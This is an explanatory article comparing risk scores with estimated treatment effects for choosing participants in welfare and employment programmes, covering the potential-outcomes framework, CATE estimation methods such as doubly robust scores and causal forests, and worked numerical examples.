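# Choosing whom to help in welfare programmes: predicted treatment effects versus risk scores

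## Two ways to decide who gets help

Targeting, in social policy, means choosing participants for a programme from a larger pool of people who qualify. Employment offices, housing services, schools, student aid offices and organisations that hand out cash all do this. When they use a statistical model to choose, the model usually predicts how badly each person will fare without help, and the people with the worst predictions get the places. An alternative is to rank people by how much the help would change their outcome. The two rankings can differ greatly, and which one an agency should use is partly a factual question and partly a moral one.

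Suppose an employment office has 500 jobseekers and 100 places in a counselling programme. The manager could give the places to the people likely to stay unemployed longest, or to the people counselling would help most. These can be different people. A warehouse worker with a ruined back may face two years without work with or without counselling, while a bookkeeper who keeps applying for the wrong jobs might need eight months to find work alone and three with advice. The bookkeeper would gain more from a place, even though the warehouse worker is at higher risk of long unemployment.

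*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples to draw the same distinction, the first taken from Jon Kleinberg and co-authors. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because they already know what an umbrella does in the rain. The second example, which is closer to counselling, is a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The doctor needs to know how the patient would do with the drug and without it, and a forecast of the illness provides only one of these.

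### Employment programmes and profiling

Counselling is one of the services for unemployed people that economists call active labour market programmes, along with training, job-search help and subsidised work. OECD countries, most of them rich, spent an average of 0.42% of GDP on these programmes in 2021, according to the OECD's *Impact evaluation of training and wage subsidies for the unemployed in Greece* (2024).

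Employment services use profiling to score or sort jobseekers by their prospects of finding work. *Statistical Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) describes several methods. Some services apply a simple rule. Until October 2018, for example, the Flemish service aimed to see jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. German caseworkers sort people by judgement after an hour-long interview. A growing number of services use a statistical model, which most often predicts the probability of long-term unemployment, defined by a threshold of six or twelve months depending on the country.

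Programmes also differ in how they use the score. The Flemish tool now sorts jobseekers into colour groups. Those with less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months go into the red group, which gets priority for counsellors' time. In the United States, a 1993 law made profiling compulsory. For two decades, states there targeted help by risk alone, ranking claimants by their predicted chance of using up their unemployment benefits and working down the list until the places ran out.

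### Potential outcomes and a fixed number of places

Let Y equal 1 if a jobseeker is in work a year after registering and 0 otherwise. Each jobseeker has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with counselling and Y(0) without it. Y(0) is the baseline outcome. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 for someone who finds work only because of the counselling, and 0 for someone whose outcome would be the same with or without it. It can also equal −1, for instance if the sessions use up time in which the person would have found a job.

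The office can never calculate this number for anyone. A person either gets the counselling or does not, and so reveals only one of the two outcomes, a difficulty that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. What an office can hope to learn is an average over people who look alike in its records. If X stands for the recorded characteristics (age, schooling, work history and so on), the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is

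τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E means "the average of" and the bar means "among people with". A CATE of 0.20 for some kind of jobseeker means that counselling 100 of them produces 20 more people in work than leaving the same 100 alone. It does not identify the 20. Nor does it exclude the possibility that counselling helped 25 people and harmed 5.

Liu and colleagues define both ways of targeting as cut-offs. Risk-based targeting gives a place to everyone whose risk score, here the predicted probability that Y(0) = 0, exceeds a threshold. Effect-based targeting applies a threshold to the estimated τ(x) instead. The budget sets the threshold in each case, so an office with places for a fifth of its jobseekers picks the level that only a fifth of them exceed.

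Which rule puts more people into work follows from a short piece of algebra in Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*. Whatever rule the office uses,

average employment = E[Y(0)] + (share of people given a place) × (average effect among those given a place).

The first term is the employment rate with no programme, which is the same under every rule. The budget sets the share of people given a place. The choice of rule therefore changes only the average effect among the people chosen, and if τ is known, ranking by τ makes that average as large as the number of places allows. A person's baseline outcome matters to this sum only if it helps predict the effect.

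### Four kinds of jobseeker

Suppose the office's 500 jobseekers fall into four kinds. The figures are invented, and they assume that the office somehow knows the true rates.

| Kind of jobseeker | People | In work after a year, without counselling | In work after a year, with counselling | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious health problems | 100 | 10% | 12% | 2 |
| Laid off from a shrinking trade | 100 | 35% | 55% | 20 |
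| Looking for a first job | 150 | 60% | 68% | 8 |
| Skills in demand | 150 | 84% | 86% | 2 |

Without counselling, 261 of the 500 are in work after a year. Risk-based targeting gives all 100 places to the people with serious health problems, since nine in ten of them would otherwise still be out of work. With counselling, twelve of them find jobs instead of ten, so the programme adds 2 jobs. Effect-based targeting gives the places to the people laid off from the shrinking trade and adds 20 jobs. A lottery among all 500 would add between 7 and 8, so in this example choosing at random gets more people into work than targeting by risk.

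An office that judged its programme by how many participants found jobs would reach yet another answer. It would prefer to counsel people with skills in demand, because 86 of every 100 would be in work a year later, even though 84 of those 86 would have found work on their own. Employment services call this deadweight, and avoiding it is one of the main purposes of profiling. The risk score avoids it in this example, but it selects people who need help badly and for whom this particular programme does little.

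The choice of rule matters more when places are scarce. With 200 places, risk-based targeting reaches the workers in shrinking trades too and adds 22 jobs, while effect-based targeting adds 28. With 500 places, everyone gets a place under either rule, so both add 37 jobs.

These results depend on the numbers in the last column. If counselling had raised employment among people with health problems from 10% to 35%, they would have been both the neediest and the ones who gained most, and the two rules would have picked the same 100 people.

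### Why agencies mostly use risk scores

Risk-based targeting has much practical appeal and is common well beyond employment offices. Sharma and Wilder list humanitarian aid, homelessness services that rank people by vulnerability scores, and school "early warning systems" that flag pupils likely to drop out.

An agency can build a risk score from records it already has. An employment service, for example, has records of who registered in past years, their characteristics and how long they stayed registered. A model learns which characteristics were associated with long unemployment and uses them to estimate the risk for new registrants. The Flemish model uses more than 400 characteristics, while the Dutch one used 20. An agency can build a risk score before the programme exists, because the score requires no information about what the programme does.

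Estimating effects is harder than predicting risk because the agency needs records of similar people who did and did not get the help, and some assurance that caseworkers did not pick the participants for reasons missing from the records. A randomised trial gives that assurance, but trials take time and money, and withholding help by lottery can look unethical. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) note in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* that predictive approaches attract agencies because they work with historical data and require no experiment.

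Even with a trial, effects are harder to estimate precisely than risks. Suppose the office has records of 400 uncounselled people from the shrinking trade. Its estimate of their 35% employment rate would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is the typical size of the chance error. If it had instead counselled a random half of the 400, its estimate of the 20-point effect would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Ranking people by effect also requires comparing effects between kinds of people. If the trial included another 400 people who were first-time jobseekers, the estimated gap between the two groups' effects, truly 12 points, would have a standard error of nearly 7. Real offices would need many such comparisons, because they want to distinguish far more than four kinds of people.

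Risk scores are also easy to check, because after a year the records show whether the people with high scores stayed unemployed. Records can't confirm a predicted treatment effect in the same way, because they don't show how the same person would have fared both with and without help.

But Liu and colleagues point out that many systems in practice do not predict the baseline outcome. They predict what happened to past clients, some of whom got help. If half of the shrinking-trade workers in the old records had received counselling, the records would show 45% of the group in work. The model would then underestimate the risk that new workers like them face without help, and would give lower priority to the kind of people for whom the programme had worked.

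The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* (2026) reports that 78% of public employment services surveyed in spring 2023 used profiling tools, while 34% had tools for deciding which programme suits which client. The 34% includes profiling systems that send people to different services according to their risk, so the share using estimated treatment effects is probably lower. Desiere and colleagues found that decisions based on profiling scores were often made without testing "what works for whom".

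### The case for each rule

Supporters of risk-based targeting can argue that giving everyone intensive help would be wasteful, because most unemployed people find work without much help. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines 553,980 spells of unemployment that began in Germany between 2010 and 2015 and finds that about 15% lasted more than a year. Intensive help for everyone from the first day would therefore go mostly to people who would not have become long-term unemployed anyway. A score that identifies early who is likely to be in that 15% lets the service help them before long-term unemployment harms them, at a cost it can afford.

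They also appeal to need. On this view, a place is well used if it goes to a person in serious trouble, and the office should not require proof beforehand that the place will help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which also uses German records, includes a formula that reflects this view. Allocating a place scores 1 if the recipient's unemployment would pass the long-term threshold and 0 otherwise, regardless of the place's effect. An office that cares about both need and results could instead give extra weight to jobs for the worst-off. In the four-group example, though, the risk ranking would come out ahead only if the office counted one job for a person with serious health problems as worth more than ten jobs for workers from shrinking trades.

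Some services have begun to doubt the empirical claim that the worst-off have the most room to improve, and that helping the neediest therefore also achieves the best results. Desiere and colleagues report that Austria and the United States had both moved towards more support for jobseekers in the middle of the risk distribution, partly because programmes may work better for them.

Those who favour effect-based targeting tend to begin with disappointing evaluations. Frölich, Lechner and Steiger (2004), in *Statistically assisted programme selection*, note that many studies of active labour market programmes find no significant effect, or even a negative one, and take this as a reason to assign programmes to the people likely to benefit. A programme with an average effect near zero may be useless for everybody, or it may help some people and hold others back, in which case its value depends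 mainly on who is assigned to it. Staghøj, Svarer and Rosholm (2010), in *Choosing the Best Training Programme*, similarly argue that assignment becomes particularly important when effects differ in ways that the records reveal. Another argument is that places that shorten unemployment save money on benefits, and the savings can pay for more places.

Athey and colleagues argue that the predicted baseline outcome is the wrong criterion for choosing whom to help, and that nobody can tell in advance whether people with low, middling or high predictions should come first. This seems logically right, at least for an agency that aims to improve outcomes. But agencies usually have good risk scores and poor estimates of treatment effects, and the argument doesn't settle what they should do in that case.

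The American system shows how easily the two aims can be confused. Eberts, O'Leary and Wandner (2002), in *Targeting Employment Services*, report that interest in targeting grew in the early 1990s out of a wish to direct spending to "clients for whom the added benefit would be greatest". The system that followed ranked people by their risk of running out of unemployment benefits. That ranking serves the original purpose only if the services have a larger effect on people with higher risk scores. Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, set out to test whether they do.

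## When the people at highest risk are also those who gain most

When a programme has a fixed number of places, giving them to the jobseekers at highest risk produces the most jobs if those are also the people the programme helps most.

### The cut-off rule

If every place costs the same and the office values a job equally whoever gets it, the best rule is effect-based targeting with a cut-off on the CATE. Any list of participants that breaks this rule includes someone whose CATE is smaller than that of someone it leaves out. Swapping the two costs nothing extra and raises expected employment by the difference between their CATEs. The office can repeat such swaps until the list contains the people above the cut-off. In the example with four kinds of jobseeker, moving one place from a first-time jobseeker (8 points) to a worker from the shrinking trade (20 points) adds 0.12 of a job on average.

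Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy (2024), in *Intervention effects based on potential benefit*, credit Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) with the best rule for when only a fixed share of people can get the treatment. If there are more places than people with positive effects, the office should leave the spare places empty.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that choosing the people with the largest CATEs may not be best when costs vary between people. If counselling through an interpreter costs twice as much, a 10-point effect with an interpreter buys fewer jobs per euro than an 8-point effect without one, so the office should rank people by effect per euro. An office that gives extra weight to the worse-off would likewise multiply each person's effect by their weight before ranking.

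The office needs only the order of the effects, not their sizes, to fill its places. *Rank-Learner* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing function of the CATE ranks people in the same order as the CATE itself. If the estimates were 5 points too high for everybody, the office would still choose the same participants as it would using the true effects.

A risk score may also rank people in this order, even though it contains no information about the programme. It matches the CATE ranking's choices for every possible number of places only if the CATE rises with risk. For one number of places, it is enough that everyone the score selects gains at least as much as everyone it leaves out. The example with four kinds of jobseeker meets this weaker condition when there are 350 places. The three groups at highest risk then include both groups with large effects, and either rule adds 34 jobs.

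### A programme that multiplies everyone's odds

The odds of finding work are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it. Someone with a 40% chance has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Suppose counselling multiplies everyone's odds by 1.65. This person's odds rise to 1.10, a 52% chance, which is a gain of 12 percentage points. Someone who starts at 5% rises to 8%, a gain of 3 points, and someone who starts at 90% rises to nearly 94%, a gain of 4. People in the middle gain most, so a graph of the gain against the baseline chance of finding work is an inverted U.

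Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, give a reason to expect this shape. Their examples come mainly from marketing. If a customer buys when their inclination to buy, U, is above zero, and an advertisement adds a fixed amount δ to U, then the advertisement changes the decisions only of people whose U was between −δ and 0. They compare this to pushing a friend into a swimming pool, which is easiest when the friend is already standing at the edge. Getting a job involves a similar threshold, because a slightly better application matters only to someone who was close to getting the offer.

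Nobody can observe U, but past records show how often people with given characteristics act without any push. If U varies around an average μ according to the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, then the baseline chance is Λ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)) and the effect is

τ = Λ(μ + δ) − Λ(μ).

Here μ is the logarithm of the odds, so adding δ to it multiplies the odds by e^δ, which is 1.65 when δ = 0.5. The effect on the probability is largest when μ = −δ/2, or a baseline probability of 44% for the same δ.

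A different programme might prevent a fifth of failures at every level of risk. Its effect would then be proportional to risk, so a risk score would pick the people who gain most. Another might depend on the skills or effort that participants bring to it. Interview coaching, for example, does nothing for people who get no interviews. If coaching raises each person's chance of success by a tenth of its starting value, it adds most for those who would do well anyway. The table gives each programme's effect in percentage points.

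| In work without help | Odds multiplied by 1.65 | A fifth of failures prevented | Success rate raised by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 60% | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 9 |

If each row has the same number of people and the office has places for a fifth of them, an office that targets by risk will choose the top row under all three programmes. This is the best choice for the programme that prevents a fixed share of failures and the worst choice for the other two. The office can't tell which programme it has from records that predate it, because the baseline rates are identical in all three cases.

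### Which side of the peak people are on

A risk score can rank people correctly even when the effect follows an inverted U. Fernández-Loría and Loría prove that, with a fixed push, the baseline chance of success can be used to order people by effect if everyone is on the same side of the peak. The people at highest risk gain most if everyone's chance is above 44%, but they gain least if everyone's chance is below 44%, so targeting by risk would then reverse the correct order.

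An office can estimate where the peak lies without running a trial, provided it can put a figure on the largest effect the programme might plausibly have. The peak is at

(1 − largest effect) / 2.

If the programme's largest effect is 12 points, it occurs among jobseekers with a 44% chance of finding work alone. If the largest effect is 30 points, it occurs at 35%. For a programme that helps, this peak is always below 50%. So if every jobseeker has a better than even chance of finding work alone, the risk ranking is right however strong the push is, as long as the push is the same for everyone.

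The answer can therefore depend on how the office defines success. Everyone in the Flemish red group has less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months. If counselling multiplied their odds by 1.65, all of them would be below the peak of 44%, and counsellors would add more jobs by starting with the people just under 35% than with those at the bottom. Over a full year, many of the same people would have a chance well above 44%. If counselling also multiplied the odds of work within a year by 1.65, counsellors would add more jobs among these people by starting with those least likely to find work. In the German records, about 85% of unemployment spells ended within a year, which suggests that for a one-year outcome most jobseekers are above the peak, where higher risk means a larger gain.

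A score that ranks people in the wrong order may still identify the right group when there are many places. In one example from Fernández-Loría and Loría, baseline chances run from 0 to 60%, and everyone above 28% has an effect above 11 points. Choosing all of those people is correct, even though the score misorders those at the top. With only a few places, that misordering would affect who is chosen.

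The push may also differ between people. Companies often offer discounts to the customers most likely to leave. The fixed-push model implies that this should work, since most customers stay. But discounts tend to appeal most to customers who were already inclined to stay, so the push is weakest for the customers the company targets. Fernández-Loría and Loría cite a 2018 study by Eva Ascarza that found high-risk customers are not always the best targets. Offering a training course to the people least likely to find jobs could fail in the same way, if the effort that makes the course useful also gets people jobs without it.

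The model also assumes that the intervention rarely does harm. This is doubtful for employment programmes, which can take time away from job searching. The harm would probably fall mostly on people with good prospects, since their searches were the most likely to succeed. If so, it would strengthen the argument for targeting by risk.

### Why the wrong target can win

The comparison so far has assumed that the office knows each person's true risk and true treatment effect. In practice it has only estimates, and its estimates of risk are usually better. An accurate risk score can therefore select people who benefit more than those selected by a poor estimate of the treatment effect, even though the effect is what the office wants to target.

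Suppose that scores and true effects are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that the average effect rises or falls in a straight line with the score. Then

average effect among those chosen = average effect in the whole pool + ρ × σ × λ(q).

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the true effect, σ is the standard deviation of true effects between people, and q is the share of people who get a place. The last term, λ(q), is how far the chosen people's average score is above the pool's average, in standard deviations. It equals the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by q. If a fifth of the pool get a place, λ(q) is 0.28/0.20, or 1.4. Each extra standard deviation of score corresponds to ρσ more points of expected effect, so the gain over a lottery is ρσ times λ(q).

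If a programme has an average effect of 5 percentage points, a standard deviation of 4, and places for a fifth of the pool, selecting people by a risk score that has a correlation of 0.4 with the treatment effect gives an average gain of 5 + 0.4 × 4 × 1.4 = 7.2 points. Selecting by a noisy estimate of the treatment effect, with a correlation of only 0.3, gives 6.7 points. A better estimate, with a correlation of 0.6, gives 8.4, and perfect knowledge of the effects would give 10.6. With 1,000 places, the risk score adds 72 jobs, the noisy estimate 67 and the better estimate 84, compared with 50 for a lottery. A risk score with a correlation of −0.2 would add only 39 jobs, fewer than the lottery.

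How well an effect score correlates with the true effect depends mostly on how much data the office has. If the score is the true effect plus an independent error with standard error s, the correlation is ρ = σ/√(σ² + s²). In this example, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a standard error of nearly 13 points, and 0.6 to one of about 5. If employment rates are like those of the workers from the shrinking trade, and a trial counsels half of the people of each kind, it would need about 60 people of each kind to reach a correlation of 0.3 and about 340 to reach 0.6. The effect score would do as well as the risk score at around 115 people of each kind. To distinguish twenty kinds of jobseeker, an office would therefore need a trial of some 2,300 people before ranking by estimated effect beat ranking by risk.

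More data improves a risk score less than it improves a prediction of treatment effects. Liu and colleagues observe that developers mostly evaluate risk scores on predictive accuracy. Greater accuracy brings the score closer to true risk, but it can't raise ρ above the correlation between true risk and the true effect. If that correlation is 0.45, even a perfect forecast of unemployment would have a ρ of only 0.45.

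Fernández-Loría and Loría illustrate the same trade-off with a simple calculation. Suppose the real variation in effects is half as large as the error in estimating them, while the real variation in outcomes is twice as large as the error in predicting them. The outcome score then correlates more strongly with true effects than the effect estimate does, provided that true outcomes and true effects correlate above 0.5. This condition is fairly demanding, and an office can't check it without some evidence on effects.

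The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship between risk and effect. If the effect instead rises and then falls as people's risk increases, the correlation may be close to zero, and the risk score would look useless under the formula. Yet the score could contain nearly all the information needed, if the office gave places to people in the middle of the risk range. Athey and colleagues used this idea in one of their models for a student-aid trial, which combines predicted baseline outcomes with an effect that is constant in log-odds.

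### What the theory proves about outcome scores

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Classification*, analyse when predicting outcomes leads to better decisions than estimating effects. An effect estimate is the difference between two predictions, one with treatment and one without, and each adds error. An outcome score needs only one prediction, so it is less noisy, although it is biased as a measure of the effect. That bias can help if people with higher scores also have larger effects.

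They identify several settings in which the outcome score should do better, including when outcomes and effects are correlated, when there is little data on one of the two conditions (for instance because few people have received the treatment), and when the decision-maker can partly correct the bias by moving the threshold for treatment. The third rarely helps an office with a fixed number of places, because the budget has already set the threshold. The first two describe many welfare agencies quite well, at least if the correlation means that people at higher risk gain more.

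Their 2021 article uses data that the advertising company Criteo released on nearly 14 million users, 85% of whom it had chosen at random to see an advertisement. Fernández-Loría and Provost trained one decision tree to estimate the advertisement's effect on each kind of user, and a second to predict who would buy without seeing it, using only the users who hadn't. The first tree had more than six times as much training data, but on users held back for testing, the second did at least as well whatever share of users the company chose to target. This was because the features that predicted purchases also predicted effects, and purchases were easier to predict.

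This result should be applied to welfare programmes with caution, because the successful tree prioritised the people most likely to buy. Few people buy any given product, so nearly everyone is below the peak of the inverted U, and those most likely to buy gain most. An employment office that copied the method would counsel the people most likely to find work without help, which is the opposite of risk-based targeting. The example is good evidence that predicted outcomes can be useful for choosing participants, but it does not support choosing the people with the worst predicted outcomes.

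Gupta, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Intervention Effectiveness*, study an agency that has no trial data of its own, only a published study showing that a programme worked elsewhere. Their method, a form of robust optimisation, looks for the choice that does best in the worst case it allows for. They prove performance guarantees for both this method and current practice, and show that the method amounts to penalising differences between the people an agency selects and the people in the original study. This makes sense because, if a trial among all jobseekers found an average effect of 5 points, a group that resembles the trial's participants should gain about that much, whereas the riskiest fifth might gain far more or far less.

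They tested the method with data from a large teaching hospital that wanted to reduce emergency visits by patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The programme was case management, in which staff coordinate a patient's care. The method's advantage over common practice was largest when patients' responses varied a lot. The formula for the average effect among those chosen implies the same for any targeting rule. If the standard deviation of effects in the earlier example were 1 point instead of 4, even perfect knowledge of who gains most would raise the average only from 5 points to 6.4.

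## Estimating how much each kind of person gains

To estimate the CATE, an analyst can take people with the same recorded characteristics and subtract the average outcome of the untreated from that of the treated. This works only if three assumptions hold, and all three can fail in welfare data.

### What the records have to satisfy

Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone got help is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, explain that this assumption lets an analyst treat people with nearly the same characteristics as if they had come from a randomised experiment.

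The assumption fails when caseworkers choose whom to counsel using information they don't record. Suppose that half of 400 workers laid off from the shrinking trade are highly motivated. Without counselling, 45% of the motivated workers and 25% of the others would find work, and counselling adds 20 points for both groups. If caseworkers send 80% of the motivated workers and 20% of the others to counselling, 61% of the counselled workers find jobs, against 29% of the rest, so the estimated effect is 32 points. If caseworkers instead favour workers who seem to be giving up, sending 80% of the less motivated and 20% of the motivated, the estimated effect is 8 points.

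An error of the same size for everyone would not change the ranking. But caseworkers probably rely on their impressions more for some jobseekers than for others, and this changes the ranking too. The problem cannot be detected from the records. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) study calls to American child-welfare hotlines in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They accept that the assumption is untestable, but think it may be reasonable in their case because the recorded variables capture most of what call screeners use when deciding whether to open an investigation. The assumption seems less safe in an employment office where a caseworker has talked to the jobseeker for an hour.

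Overlap requires that every kind of person had some chance of getting the help and some chance of going without. Strict risk-based targeting removes almost all of it. If an office counsels everyone above a cut-off on the risk score and nobody below, its records contain no uncounselled people at high risk and no counselled people at low risk. Only people close to the cut-off can be compared with similar people who were treated differently, so the office has little evidence on whether ranking by risk was a good idea. Caseworkers who make exceptions restore some overlap, but those exceptions are also the decisions most likely to have been influenced by unrecorded reasons.

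No interference means that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable for child welfare, since investigating one family is unlikely to affect another, and they give all the children in a family the same treatment status. The assumption is more doubtful for jobseekers, because a counselled person may take a job that someone else would have got. A randomised trial ensures unconfoundedness and overlap by design, but it doesn't rule out interference.

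### The causal problem inside a risk score

A risk score trained on everyone in the old records mixes in the help that some of them got, so it does not predict Y(0). If unconfoundedness holds, people with characteristics x have an average recorded outcome of

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y(0) | X = x] + e(x) × τ(x),

where e(x) is the share of them who were treated. The last term is the error. It is largest for the people whom the programme reached most often and helped most.

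Suppose two groups each have a 35% chance of finding work without counselling, and counselling would raise that chance by 20 percentage points for both, but caseworkers counselled 80% of one group and 10% of the other. The records show 51% of the first group in work and 37% of the second. A model trained on these records would put the rarely counselled group ahead in the queue, although both groups have the same need and would gain equally. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) describes the same problem in medicine, and warns that a fairness check that ignores it could pass a model that discriminates against one group.

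Coston and colleagues recommend training the model only on people who went without the intervention. This requires weaker assumptions than estimating an effect. Treatment must be unrelated to Y(0) among people with the same recorded characteristics, and every kind of person must have had some chance of going untreated, so the analyst drops cases where treatment was nearly certain. Unrecorded motivation can still bias the predictions. In the example where caseworkers favoured motivated workers, 29% of the uncounselled workers found jobs, but 35% of the whole group would have done so without counselling, so a model trained on the uncounselled workers would overstate the risk of not finding a job.

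Risk scores require no causal assumptions if the records predate the programme, or if the programme reached so few people that it hardly affected the averages. But an agency that has run a large programme for years needs causal assumptions even to predict how people would fare without it. This weakens one of the practical arguments for risk scores, which is that they avoid such assumptions.

### Two outcome models and uplift modelling

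The simplest estimator, called a T-learner, uses two models to predict outcomes from a person's characteristics, x. One model, μ̂₁(x), is trained on the records of treated people, and the other, μ̂₀(x), on the records of untreated people. The estimated effect is μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x). Any standard prediction software can fit both models.

Each model is built to predict outcomes well, but the difference between two good predictions can be a poor estimate of the treatment effect. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) shows this with 1,000 simulated people for whom the treatment does nothing. Their outcomes follow a jagged curve along a single characteristic. The treatment goes to 90% of people in one half of that characteristic's range and 10% in the other. Where few people are treated, the model for the treated has too little data to follow the curve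 and smooths it out, while the model for the untreated follows it. Subtracting one from the other leaves bumps that look like differences in effect, so an office that used these estimates would rank people by modelling error.

Marketing analysts faced the same estimation problem with direct mail. Companies used to send catalogues and offers to the customers most likely to buy, many of whom would have bought anyway. Around the turn of the century, some analysts began to predict the difference a mailing made, using a random group of customers left off the mailing list for comparison. This method became known as uplift modelling. Companies can do this easily because leaving some customers off a list at random costs little and few people object. Marketers also popularised a division of customers into four types, which also exist among jobseekers: those who buy only if contacted, those who buy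 either way, those who never buy, and those whom the contact puts off.

### The doubly robust score

An analyst can avoid subtracting two models' predictions by giving each person a score whose average equals the treatment effect. The simplest version multiplies a treated person's outcome by 1/e(x) and an untreated person's by −1/(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the person's probability of treatment. If half of everyone is treated, a treated person who finds work scores 2, an untreated person who finds work scores −2, and everyone else scores 0. With employment of 60% among the treated and 50% among the untreated, the scores average 0.1, which matches the 10-percentage-point effect, but they are extremely noisy.

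The doubly robust score reduces the noise by combining this weighting with the two outcome models. With W = 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, it is

Γ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + [(W − ê(x)) / (ê(x)(1 − ê(x)))] × (Y − μ̂_W(x)).

Each person's score starts from the predicted difference. It then adds a correction based on how far their actual outcome was from the prediction for the treatment they got. The correction is larger if that treatment was unusual for people like them.

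Suppose a person has a 0.5 chance of being counselled, and their predicted chance of finding work is 0.6 with counselling and 0.5 without. If they find work, their score is 0.1 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.9 if they were counselled and 0.1 − 2 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.9 if they were not.

| | Found work | Did not find work |
|---|---|---|
| Counselled | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Not counselled | −0.9 | 1.1 |

A score can be 1.1 or −1.1, but no one's treatment effect can be, so we can learn almost nothing about a person from their score alone. If the predictions are right, the scores average 0.1, but their standard deviation is about 1, ten times the effect. The average over 400 people has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,450 people, or nearly 5,500 with the simpler weighted outcomes.

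The score is called doubly robust because its average is right if either the outcome models or the treatment probabilities are right. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for counselled people when the truth is 0.6, so the predicted difference is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Counselled people's outcomes then average 0.2 below their predictions, and the correction brings the average score back to 0.1. If the model also uses a treatment probability of 0.5 when caseworkers counselled 80% of people, the correction is too large and the average score is −0.02.

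Kennedy's DR-learner turns the scores into an estimate of the CATE. The analyst divides the data into three parts and estimates the treatment probabilities on one and the outcome models on another. These give scores for the people in the third part, and an ordinary prediction model then relates those scores to the people's characteristics. The parts can swap roles so that every record is used in every step. Kennedy proves that the method does about as well as if the true scores were available, apart from an extra error that depends on the product of the errors in the two first-stage models, so two moderately good models can be enough. In 500 repetitions of the simulation with no effect, the doubly robust method had about a hundredth of the squared bias of the two-model method, although that simulation was designed to show the two-model method's weakness.

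Poor overlap remains a problem. *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) notes that weighting can produce high variance when some treatment probabilities are small. The doubly robust score reduces this variance but does not eliminate it. If only 2% of people like the one in the example got counselling, a counselled person who found work would score 20.1, and a few such people could determine the ranking.

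### Causal forests and honest splitting

A causal forest searches for groups of people whose treatment effects differ. In the version that Wager and Athey use for most of their analysis, the computer draws a random subsample of the records and divides it in half. It uses one half to build a decision tree. It might split jobseekers at age 45, for instance, if that produces the largest difference in estimated effects, and it keeps splitting until the groups at the ends of the branches, called leaves, are small. It uses the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf, as the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people. It repeats this for many subsamples and averages over all the trees to get each person's estimated effect.

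Using one half of the sample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects is called honest splitting. A search through many possible splits tends to pick ones where the difference in effects looks large partly by chance, and estimating the effects from the same people would include that chance difference in the estimates. Wager and Athey prove that, under certain conditions, the errors of an honest forest are approximately normal in large samples, so analysts can put confidence intervals around its estimates.

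Honesty can make a forest less accurate, because each tree has less data with which to find the groups. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) compared honest and ordinary forests in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, using 7,004 benchmark datasets that combine real characteristics with simulated outcomes. The ordinary forests were more accurate on about three quarters of the datasets. Where effects differed strongly between people, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. In the tenth of datasets where the differences were hardest to detect, they needed about 7% less data than ordinary forests.

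Employment programmes are probably among the harder cases. If effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the previous section's example, and about half of people find work, the variance of effects is less than 1% of the variance in outcomes due to chance. Honest splitting therefore looks like the better choice, but Hou and Fernández-Loría also suggest that when the signal is this weak, an agency may do better not to use a causal forest.

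*Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) shows that trees that split wherever the estimated gain is largest often split off very small groups, even in a randomised trial where everyone has the same effect. A leaf might contain three counselled people who all found work and three uncounselled people who did not, which gives an estimated effect of 100 percentage points. Some people's estimates can therefore be badly wrong even when the average error across the population is small, and honest splitting does not fix this. More data may barely help, since the worst error can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size.

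These errors matter a lot for targeting, because an office that gives places to the people with the largest estimates will pick people whose estimates contain them. Averaging many trees should help, but the existing guarantees for forests assume that every split leaves a reasonable share of people on both sides, which the standard splitting method does not ensure. Analysts can require larger leaves, but larger leaves mix people whose true effects differ.

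### Choosing a simple rule directly

An agency can choose a good rule without estimating the effect for each person. In *Who Should Be Treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) propose that it list the rules it would be willing to use, estimate from the data how well people would fare on average under each, and pick the one with the highest estimate. They call this empirical welfare maximisation. The chosen rule's regret is the gap between its average outcome and that of the best rule on the list. When the treatment probabilities are known, as in a trial, regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data, and no method can guarantee a faster rate in general.

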